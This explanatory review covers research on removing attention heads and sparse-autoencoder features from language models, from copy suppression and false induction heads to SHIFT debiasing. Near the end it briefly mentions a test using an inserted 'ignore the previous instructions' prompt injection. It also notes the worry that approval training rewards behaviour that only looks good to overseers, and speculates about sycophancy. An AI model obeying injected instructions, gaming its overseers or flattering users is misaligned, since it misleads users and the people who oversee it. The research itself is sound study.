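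Each signal therefore ends up in one head. Which head that is depends on the random starting values, and it is independent for each signal. The head holding $U$ avoids the head holding $V$ with probability 2/3, and likewise for $W$, so $U$ has a head to itself with probability $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. Deleting that head takes $U$ out of the prediction and changes almost nothing else. With $a = 2$, the results are:

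| | Weight on $U$ | Task A's error | Task B's error | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head deleted | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Task A becomes perfect, task B gets worse by three times as much as task A improved, and the joint loss doubles.

This is the simplest form of task conflict. The data contain no noise, and training reached the lowest joint loss this model can achieve, so the harmful head is part of a trade-off between the tasks, not a flaw that training failed to remove. Deleting it looks like a repair only if the test covers task A alone.

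The proof depends on strong simplifications. The model receives the three signals already separated, its heads cannot mix them, and its parameters start very close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues say that the theorem describes one possible mechanism and does not show what caused the gains in SmolLM3, Qwen and Llama. They do not claim that every model has such heads for every task. They also have not settled whether the search would find the same heads with a different sample of questions.

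The small model also cannot adjust its weight on $U$ to suit the task. A language model can usually identify the type of question from the prompt and has many layers in which to use that information, so it could learn to use a signal for some questions and ignore it for others. Conflicts of this kind presumably survive only where a model has not learned to make that distinction.

### Conflict in larger models

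Evidence of task conflict in a real model has to include the losses as well as the gains, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They asked models for capitals the models had learned, but put a false statement before the question, such as "The capital of France is Rome." Some heads in the later layers retrieved the learned answer, "Paris", while others copied "Rome" from the prompt. Averaged over eight models, the intact models gave the learned capital 49.7% of the time and the one in the prompt 50.3%. Removing heads that copied from the prompt raised the share of learned answers to 93.7%, and removing heads that retrieved learned answers raised the share taken from the prompt to 88.8%.

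Neither change makes the models better in general, because users need a model to follow the prompt when it contains a newly updated document but not when that document is wrong.

Weakening heads can also improve results on inputs that were not used to choose them. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 captioned photographs to search for harmful heads in the image-processing part of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They weakened the chosen heads rather than zeroing them, cutting the weight each one gave to the image to a tenth and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The best sets typically contained 30 to 40% of the heads. Recall, which measures how often the right match is among the top results, rose on almost every test, by as much as 11.1 points in a Chinese version of CLIP. Weakening heads chosen on one collection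 of Chinese-captioned photographs worked nearly as well on another.

On a benchmark that also includes other kinds of image, switching off heads made the smallest CLIP model rank the right image first more often for natural images (77.4%, up from 74.8%) but less often for images of code, calculations and text (14.6%, down from 17.1%). Nearly all of this fall came from the images of code, where the rate went from 27.7% to 20.3%. Lin and colleagues blame the difference between these images and the ones used in the search, and CLIP's limited ability to reason about code or numbers. That limited ability explains why the score was already low, but not why it fell. The fall more likely happened because some of the heads that lowered scores on photographs were useful for code.

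A head can also make the output worse without favouring a different answer. The weights a standard head gives to tokens must add up to 1, so it still copies something into the residual stream when no token is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model in which one token of each sequence carries a signal and the rest are noise. Different heads learn to pick out different signals, and any head that does not match the signal in the current sequence adds noise to the output.

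In their model, turning such a head down permanently solves only part of the problem, because a head that is useless for one sequence may be needed for the next. Versions of attention that can switch a head off for a particular input do better. The conflict is milder than the one in the theorem, because the unneeded head adds noise rather than a competing answer, but deleting it still makes the model worse on other inputs. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, whose other weights can filter out some of the noise. Sagitova and colleagues also point out that redundant heads end up doing no harm in a different simplified model, one for linear regression.

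### Heads that help on one question and hurt on another

If a head's usefulness depends on the input, the best head to remove should vary from question to question. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) tested this with mathematics in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*. They removed one head at a time from four layers of four models and ran each altered model on 500 problems. In one small model trained for mathematics, removing a head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. They chose that head from many by its results on the same problems, so the figure probably overstates the gain. Removing one head in the first layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

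Their method, SPRINT, uses training questions to learn which heads to remove to get right answers on which kinds of question. For a new question, it selects the $N$ most promising heads and produces $N$ answers, each with a different one of those heads removed. A question counts as solved if any of the $N$ answers is right. SPRINT beat both ordinary repeated sampling and choosing at random among generally good removals at nearly every value of $N$.

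With several answers, part of that success may come from variety. Ten models that make different mistakes will produce at least one right answer more often than ten near-copies, even if none of them is better than the original. Someone without the answer key would also still have to choose among the answers. Neither problem arises when $N$ is 1, and SPRINT's advantage was largest when $N$ was between 1 and 4, so the choice of head does seem to depend on the question in a way that can be learned.

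In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to sort attention heads by their effect on a task. They gave every head in four Llama 3 models a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and trained only the gates, to make the right answers more probable. A gate can end up near 1 because the head helps, or because the head makes no difference and nothing moved the gate. To tell these apart, they trained the gates once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high under both pushes, interfering if its gate stays low under both, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push.

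They repeated the procedure ten times, with different random seeds, for each of three kinds of task. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the Llama model in which Nguyen and colleagues found helpful removals, 47.2% of heads interfered with mathematics in at least one run, but only 0.1%, or about one head out of 672, did so in all ten. No head consistently interfered with syntax or commonsense questions. The share of heads that consistently helped was 0.7% for syntax, 3.0% for commonsense questions and 18.3% for mathematics.

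Some of this variation may be noise in the training of the gates. Nam and colleagues think most models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head may help or interfere depending on which others are active. Their explanation fits the gains from removing three heads, because Nguyen and colleagues measured those gains with all the other heads switched on. But it suggests that a head is harmful only in combination with certain others, so removing it may stop helping once someone fine-tunes the model or removes something else.

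Switching off too many heads reverses the gains. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) studied three models that write code. It ranked their heads by how much each head's attention pattern helped a classifier predict whether the model's next token would be right, then zeroed between 1 and 800 heads. Removing a few highly ranked heads fixed more predictions than it broke, for a net gain of up to 271 in a test of 2,000. Removing 100 to 400, depending on the model and task, broke every prediction that had been right. Removing random heads made performance decline gradually.

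Switching off heads associated with right predictions raised scores, and so did switching off heads associated with wrong ones. So the ranking does not seem to separate helpful heads from harmful ones. The paper suggests that a model contains competing circuits for the same task and that removing a few heads resolves the competition, but it does not test this.

The choice of test cases may also have made the removals look more helpful than they would be in ordinary use. The intact model had got half of the 2,000 predictions right and half wrong. In an invented example, a removal fixes 371 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and breaks 100 of the 1,000 right ones, for a net gain of 271. A model that is right 80% of the time in ordinary use has far fewer mistakes to fix. The same removal would fix 37.1% of the 20% it gets wrong, a gain of 7.4 points, and break 10% of the 80% it gets right, a loss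 of 8 points. Its accuracy would fall slightly.

### Removing heads to reduce memorised text

Removing heads sometimes damages an ability that people would prefer a model not to have. Language models can reproduce passages from their training text word for word, which raises privacy and copyright problems. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models and counted how many such passages each model could still complete. They trained on-off gates to switch off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and did not look for heads involved in memorisation.

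In GPT-2-XL this removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. Given the first 32 tokens of a memorised passage, the intact model reproduced the next 32 exactly in 5,540 cases and the reduced model did so in 473, a fall of 91.5%. Perplexity on separate Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. The Pythia models lost fewer heads and their perplexity improved less, from 7.56 to 7.32 in one and from 6.90 to 6.73 in the other.

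Choosing which of 1,200 heads to keep is a light form of training, which may help explain how a model could lose most of its heads and get better at predicting text. The training text here was Wikipedia, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured perplexity only on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so the reduced model may be worse on other kinds of writing. When they instead chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates removed a different set. Perplexity on that test improved slightly in GPT-2-XL and got slightly worse in both Pythia models, while memorisation again fell sharply.

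Task conflict fits these results well. A model that can recite a training passage predicts it almost perfectly, so heads that help with recitation can lower the training loss without helping the model on new Wikipedia articles.

The random control shows that the fall in memorisation is not specific to the chosen heads. Removing 729 random heads from GPT-2-XL left only 330 memorised passages, fewer than the targeted removal did, but perplexity rose to 146.82. A model that predicts text that badly can hardly recite it. In the Pythia models, random removal left more 32-token passages intact than targeted removal did, but it still eliminated over three-quarters of them. What the targeted choice achieved was to keep the model working. (The paper gives identical random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL in the Wikipedia and LAMBADA experiments, although the second removed 171 fewer heads, so one set of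 figures is probably a mistake.)

Some evidence suggests that the targeted removal affected memorised passages more than other text. In GPT-2-XL, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. However, counting exact copies exaggerates the change, because one wrong token stops a passage from counting as a copy. If the model had a 92.6% chance of getting each token right, it would complete all 32 in about 8.5% of cases, which is roughly the share of memorised passages it still copied exactly. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that their result does not guarantee privacy, because longer prompts or a different way of sampling might still recover the text.

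## Attention heads that favour the wrong answer

Researchers chose most of the heads in the experiments above by how removing them changed a score, without knowing what the heads computed. They understand two groups of harmful-looking heads better, and both groups also do something useful. One makes the model less likely to choose the right name in a sentence-completion task, and the other copies wrong labels from the prompt.

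### Heads that push against "Mary"

GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it does this. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

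Wang and colleagues tested which heads acted directly on the answer by replacing what each head added to the final scores with what it added when the sentence contained three unrelated names. This reduced Mary's lead when they did it to a name mover, but increased it when they did it to head 10.7 or head 11.10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting from 0). These two heads attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but they lower her score. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and guessed that they limit the model's loss when its answer is wrong by making it less confident.

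The model already gets nearly every sentence right, so removing these heads can hardly raise its accuracy. Removing them does increase the margin by which the model favours "Mary", which is the main score researchers use for this task.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

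1. Earlier layers predict "love", copying it from earlier in the sentence.
2. Head 10.7 attends to places in the text where the currently predicted word has already occurred, which here means the first "love".
3. The head lowers the score of the word it attends to, so "love" falls and "war" can win.

The same steps explain the result with Mary. The name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers the score for "Mary". The head does this whether or not the copied word is correct.

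The head's weights show the second and third steps. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when McDougall and colleagues fed the head a prediction of a token, it attended to that token more than to any other. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when they made the head attend to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. Many of the exceptions were words like "of" and "the".

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped out everything else. They kept what the head copied from the few context words that the model was predicting most strongly, and of that only the part that lowered each word's own score. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

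$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change after stripping the head down}}{\text{average change after removing its direct effect}}$$

The result was 76.9%, but it falls to 45% when measured by absolute change in loss. The same stripped-down procedure also explained more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less distinctive than it sounds. The evidence from the weights is more specific to this head.

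### What deleting the head costs

Removing head 10.7's direct effect raised the model's loss on web text by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Perplexity rose by about 1%, which is small, but this comes from only one of the model's 144 heads. On text such as "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes another "Adobe" less likely and so helps the model predict "passwords".

Head 10.7 helps on average, but McDougall and colleagues found almost as many places in the text where it worsened the prediction as places where it improved it. Most heads in the last three layers did direct harm at more than a quarter of positions, and two heads did harm at most positions while still helping on average. One could therefore collect a large set of real sentences on which deleting a useful head improves the predictions. The sentences about Mary and John are in effect such a set. Head 10.7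 shows the conflict from Nguyen and colleagues' theorem in a trained model, except that the two "tasks" are different places in ordinary text.

Head 10.7 also affects calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Most late heads concentrate probability on a few tokens, but this one spreads it out and reduces overconfidence. (The paper states that removing the head turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, but its measurements contradict this, so the two words are probably swapped.) Better calibration fits Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging, but it could also be a side effect if the head developed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

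Dahiya and Blondin (2026) give some support to the second idea in *Copying Before Suppression*. They tested several Pythia models on the Mary and John task throughout training and found an early period in which the models preferred the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters ranked "Mary" above "John" in only 31.7% of sentences, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. They selected heads that pushed towards "John", then tested the same heads on sentences with new names and wording by replacing their outputs with averages. This raised Mary's score relative to John's by 0.80 logits in this model and by 0.29 and 0.38 in two larger ones.

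In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, another head lowers the score for "John". At step 2,000, that head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention, so copying developed before suppression. Suppression helps here because it lowers the score for the wrong name, whereas GPT-2's negative heads lower the score for the right one.

The effect of a removal can also reverse during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's activations at the second "John" with random numbers, which raised Mary's relative score by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. A removal that helps one version of a model may therefore do harm after further training.

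Copy suppression is weaker in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found it in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but on the Mary and John task those models' heads no longer divided into helpers and opponents. Newer models still contain heads that lower particular answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified heads in Gemma 3 that help lower the original answer when a question is negated. In the 4-billion-parameter version, resetting five of these heads to their output on the original question moved the answer scores 29.5% of the way back, compared with 12.0% for random heads. A test with no negated questions would not reveal what these heads do.

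### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected GPT-2 to fail the task, but Mary's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally supply the answer, had started copying "Mary" to the output. This compensation by later parts of a model is called self-repair.

The negative heads also contribute to self-repair. They suppress "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it, so removing the name movers leaves less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10. These two heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is removed, the copied word is still strongly predicted at layer 11, and 11.10 suppresses it more. Deleting one negative head therefore shows only part of the effect of suppression.

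Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They compared the actual change in the right token's score with the change in the deleted head's own contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{head's contribution}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and deleting it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so deleting a head that had been adding to the right answer's score raised that score.

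In any experiment that judges a part of a model by deleting it, an important head can look useless because other heads take over its role. If deleting a head raises a score, that does not prove the head favoured the wrong answer, because the gain may come from how later parts responded.

Some of the compensation comes from arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects the vector's length. Deleting a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. With no other reaction, the change in the right token's score is

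$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{head's contribution}$$

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head adds 0.2 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Deleting the head raises the score by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.2 \approx 0.1$, even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling can make up for 30% of a late head's contribution. Zeroing makes the problem worse. On the tokens where one head they examined contributed most, zeroing its output shortened the vector every time, while substituting its output from unrelated text did so 91% of the time.

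Rescaling multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, so on its own it should hardly ever change which answer scores highest. It can distort results measured in logits or probabilities, such as Mary's lead, but it is unlikely to explain the accuracy gains that Nguyen and colleagues got by zeroing up to three heads. Changes in the output of later heads and neurons could still contribute to those gains.

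### Wrong labels in the prompt

The second group of heads appears when a prompt includes labelled examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 short labelled texts, followed by a new text to label. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others. In a toy version of the swap, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". The main tests used 14 datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic.

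GPT-J's accuracy averaged 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones. As the number of swapped examples grew, the model increasingly chose the swapped label over other wrong ones, so confusion alone does not explain its errors.

On a task with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the whole dataset, rather than above the other label's probability. This meant that a criterion shift, a general lean towards one label, could not raise or lower the score.

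They then used a method called the logit lens to see how the answer developed inside the model. It applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with right and swapped examples through roughly the first half of the 28 layers, after which accuracy with swapped examples fell. On all but one dataset, stopping after 16 layers gave better answers than running the whole model, a pattern the paper calls overthinking.

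Zeroing different parts of the later layers showed where the decline came from. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Labels in prompt | Intact | Late heads zeroed | Late feed-forward layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | swapped | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | swapped | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
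| GPT-NeoX | swapped | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

The late attention heads account for nearly all of the effect in GPT-J, but zeroing them did not help in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models.

Halawi and colleagues next looked for the heads responsible in GPT-J. They used the toy task to find heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same category as the new item. When the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the label "sport" that follows "tomato" and "garlic". Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, named after induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

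Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between right and swapped examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with right examples fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely improved accuracy with swapped examples and sometimes widened the gap. The 38.9% figure averages the percentage reductions for each dataset, so a dataset with a tiny gap counts as much as one with a large gap. The heads were chosen using a toy task that was not among the 14, so the result can't be due to choosing heads that happened to suit these datasets.

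The heads' outputs also fit this account. On the toy task, the five heads raised the swapped label's score by an average of 6.5 logits more than the right label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

### Whether the right answer was already there

A rise in accuracy with swapped labels does not by itself show that GPT-J had the right answer and overrode it. On a two-label task, a model that copied the swapped labels perfectly would score 0%, and a deletion that destroyed all its information about the task would raise its score to 50%, the level of random guessing.

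That explanation is unlikely, because deleting these five heads lowered GPT-J's accuracy only slightly when the examples had right labels. If GPT-J had relied on the heads to know how to classify, its accuracy should have fallen much more. On film reviews with swapped examples, the middle layers did better than chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". The middle layers must therefore have been using the meanings of "positive" and "negative", which the model had learned before it saw the prompt.

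This was the strongest early evidence that a model can have a right answer and then override it. GPT-J's answer became worse from one layer to the next, and deleting the heads that wrote the wrong labels reversed part of this decline. Unlike a probe, the logit lens reads the answer using the model's own final step. LASER's results are weaker evidence of overriding because a rare fact may have scored lower than "the" all along.

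Most of the gap remained, though. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the responsible parts or that zeroing may itself have done damage. The pattern also depended on wording. Accuracy rose and then fell through the layers for 10 of the 15 phrasings they tried for the film-review prompt.

### When the examples are meant

Copying labels that contradict the usual meaning of words is a mistake only if the user did not intend them. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the intended answer is 7. All six models could learn the rule from the examples, and two were almost perfect after eight examples. If a researcher scored the same prompts by ordinary arithmetic, the models would appear to be copying errors.

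In Gemma-2 9B, six heads in the later layers account for much of this behaviour. Other heads first encode, at each example's answer, that it differs from the expected sum. The six heads then attend to those answers and carry the difference to the new question. Each of the six supplies part of the rule. When the ordinary sum is $x$, one head promotes $x+1$, another suppresses $x$, and another promotes all the digits above $x$. Ye and colleagues call the six "function induction heads" because they carry over an operation instead of a word.

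With 16 examples, the intact model followed the unusual rule 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the six heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on a prompt of normal sums, and the model gave the normal answer 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The replacement may have done more than remove the rule, because outputs from a prompt of normal sums could themselves favour the normal answer. Dahiya and Blondin used averaged outputs to avoid this problem.

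The same six heads help with other tasks, including sums in base 8, where 52 + 17 is 71. Replacing them in this task prevents some errors but also stops the model from getting some sums right. Some sums have the same answer in base 8 and base 10, such as 60 + 16 = 76. On 100 of these, the intact model wrongly adjusted the answer 7 times, and the model with the heads replaced never did. On two sets of 100 sums whose answers differ between the bases, the intact model made the right adjustment only 16 times in one set and 14 in the other, and the model with the heads replaced never made it. A test containing only sums with the same answer in both bases would show the replacement fixing every error.

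GPT-J's false induction heads and Gemma's function induction heads both sit in later layers, attend to the answers of earlier examples, and pull the model away from its usual response, but nobody has shown that they are the same mechanism. If the false induction heads also help GPT-J learn unusual rules that the user intends, removing them would weaken that ability. Halawi and colleagues' check with correct labels would have missed this loss, because a model can label those texts correctly without learning anything new from the examples. A better check would use labels that look wrong but are deliberate, such as a private code in which "sport" means vegetable.

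Sometimes the model clearly should not follow the prompt. Halawi and colleagues ran a preliminary test with prompts that contained an inserted order to ignore the previous instructions and output "NONE". GPT-NeoX again did better when they stopped it at a middle layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, may also work like function induction, but they have not tested this.

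## Deleting gender features from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) started from a known fault rather than an unexplained gain in score. They trained a classifier on data that gave it a bias, searched it for features irrelevant to its task, and deleted them. They call the method SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Their experiment is the clearest case of a learned bias, because they introduced the bias themselves.

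### A training set that confounds gender with profession

The data are short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, which LASER's gender-guessing test also used. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on a set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Sorting these people by gender gives the same result as sorting them by profession, so the classifier could fit the labels using either. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

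This extreme design reflects a worry about training AI systems on human approval. If good behaviour and behaviour that only looks good to the overseer earn the same reward, the training labels can't distinguish them either.

The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It averages the model's activations in the second-to-last layer over all the tokens of a biography and computes a weighted sum of the averages. Training adjusted only the probe's weights.

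### Choosing features by what they mean

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of every layer. Their method has four steps.

1. Find the features that drive the classifier. If $L$ is the classifier's loss, $-\log p(\text{right label})$, the effect of a feature with strength $f_i$ is
$$\text{effect}_i = L(\text{with } f_i \text{ set to } 0) - L(\text{intact}) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}$$
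The approximation avoids a separate run for every feature. To make it more accurate, they used gradients at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. This step picked out 67 features.
2. Have a person judge each feature, by looking at the text that activates it most and the tokens whose probability changes most without it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
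3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same confounded biographies with the features still switched off.

None of these steps uses a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor.

### What the removal changed

These are accuracies on the balanced set, in per cent:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on confounded data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
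| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, with the probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the same answers would be correct if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

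Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also show which groups gained. The biased classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the gender features raised accuracy on the second pair to about 84.5% and lowered it on the first to about 92.5%. Retraining then improved both. Removing the same number of random features changed no figure by more than 0.1 percentage points.

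Gender still predicted profession in the confounded data used for retraining, so the probe could have relearned the bias from whatever gender information was left. It didn't, which suggests that the 55 deleted features carried most of the gender information the probe could easily use.

For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to select the 55 features that contributed most to guessing gender. This selection used information that SHIFT is meant to do without, yet profession accuracy was the same as SHIFT's. SHIFT's lead on the worst group is less certain. If the four groups are equal in size, the comparison's worst-group accuracy can't be below 68.4%, given the other two figures in that row, so the reported 62.9% is probably a mistake or comes from a different set of examples.

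The researchers couldn't apply SHIFT to neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the features in this task an average of 81.5 for interpretability and the neurons 36.0. Even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons and replaced them with their averages, the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time, so those neurons evidently held only part of the gender information.

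### Why this is stronger evidence of a bias

LASER picked whichever edit scored best on these biographies, so the score couldn't show why the edit worked. Marks and colleagues knew the fault before they looked for its cause, and they chose features by meaning instead of by test score, so they could use the score to check their explanation. If gender features caused the errors, removing them should help female professors and male nurses in particular, and it did.

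After retraining, accuracy was at least 89% in all four groups, which also rules out a criterion shift as the explanation. A classifier that only became more likely to answer "nurse" would do better on nurses and worse on professors.

The bias, though, was in the probe's weights rather than in the removed features, which Pythia presumably uses to predict words like "husband" in ordinary text. SHIFT worked by removing the information those weights relied on. Deleting the same features from a model that writes text could easily make it worse, which would be a task conflict. The experiment doesn't measure this, because the edited model only had to classify.

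### Deleting the words instead

The task may be too easy to show that SHIFT is needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that it was nearly enough to remove the ten of the 55 features that describe the embedding, which is each token's starting vector. This gave 85.6% accuracy on profession overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when the other 45 were removed.

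Features of the embedding can reflect little more than which words are in the text, so the post tests deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. A probe trained on layer 1 activations from the confounded data then reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had trained their probe, deleting words gave only 86.5%. Later layers may encode gender inferred from remaining clues, such as first names, in which case removing features would have an advantage over deleting words.

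One reply to the post accepts the criticism but argues that the experiment still shows SHIFT does what it was designed to do, since retraining could have brought the bias back and didn't. The experiment does not show that SHIFT beats simpler methods, and SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. The reply also points out that deleting words requires knowing about the bias beforehand, whereas inspecting features could reveal a bias nobody had noticed. This experiment can't demonstrate that advantage, because the experimenters planted the bias themselves.

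### Replacing the human judge

The method also depends on people describing features correctly. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often named a feature's topic and missed its grammatical role. Even an accurate description can be incomplete. For example, a feature that responds to nursing might respond more strongly in biographies of women, and a person who labelled it "nursing" would keep it.

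Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss real connections, which here means deleting features the classifier needs. To compensate, they kept any feature the judge connected even faintly with profession.

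The automated versions still worked on Pythia-70M. Profession accuracy rose from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. These are the best results from many autoencoders, so a typical one would do less well.

On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the probe trained on professors and nurses with confounded gender and profession labels had mostly learned profession. Its answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore removed the profession features instead, which raised the gender score to 83% and lowered the profession score to 65%. Whether this is a correction or damage depends entirely on which label the experimenter treats as correct. Training details, such as how many examples the probe processes at a time, also affect how strongly it learns each signal.

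### Removal alone does less in larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared SHIFT with a faster method, CircuitLasso, on three models. CircuitLasso replaces the search through gradients with a regression that predicts the profession from the strengths of the features in one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero:

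$$\min_{A}\; \text{prediction loss}(y, A^\top z) + \lambda \sum_i |A_i|$$

Here $z$ holds the feature strengths, $y$ is the profession and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender.

The comparison also includes concept bottleneck probing, which chooses what to keep instead of what to remove. In the version that Marks and colleagues used, it measures how similar a biography's activations are to those for 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities alone. Each cell gives profession accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

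| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |

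CircuitLasso is about as accurate as SHIFT and much faster. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends judging features.

The rows without retraining are the better test of whether removal corrects a model. In both Gemma models, SHIFT's removal alone raised profession accuracy by only three to six points, and most of its improvement came from retraining the probe afterwards. The concept bottleneck did far better without retraining.

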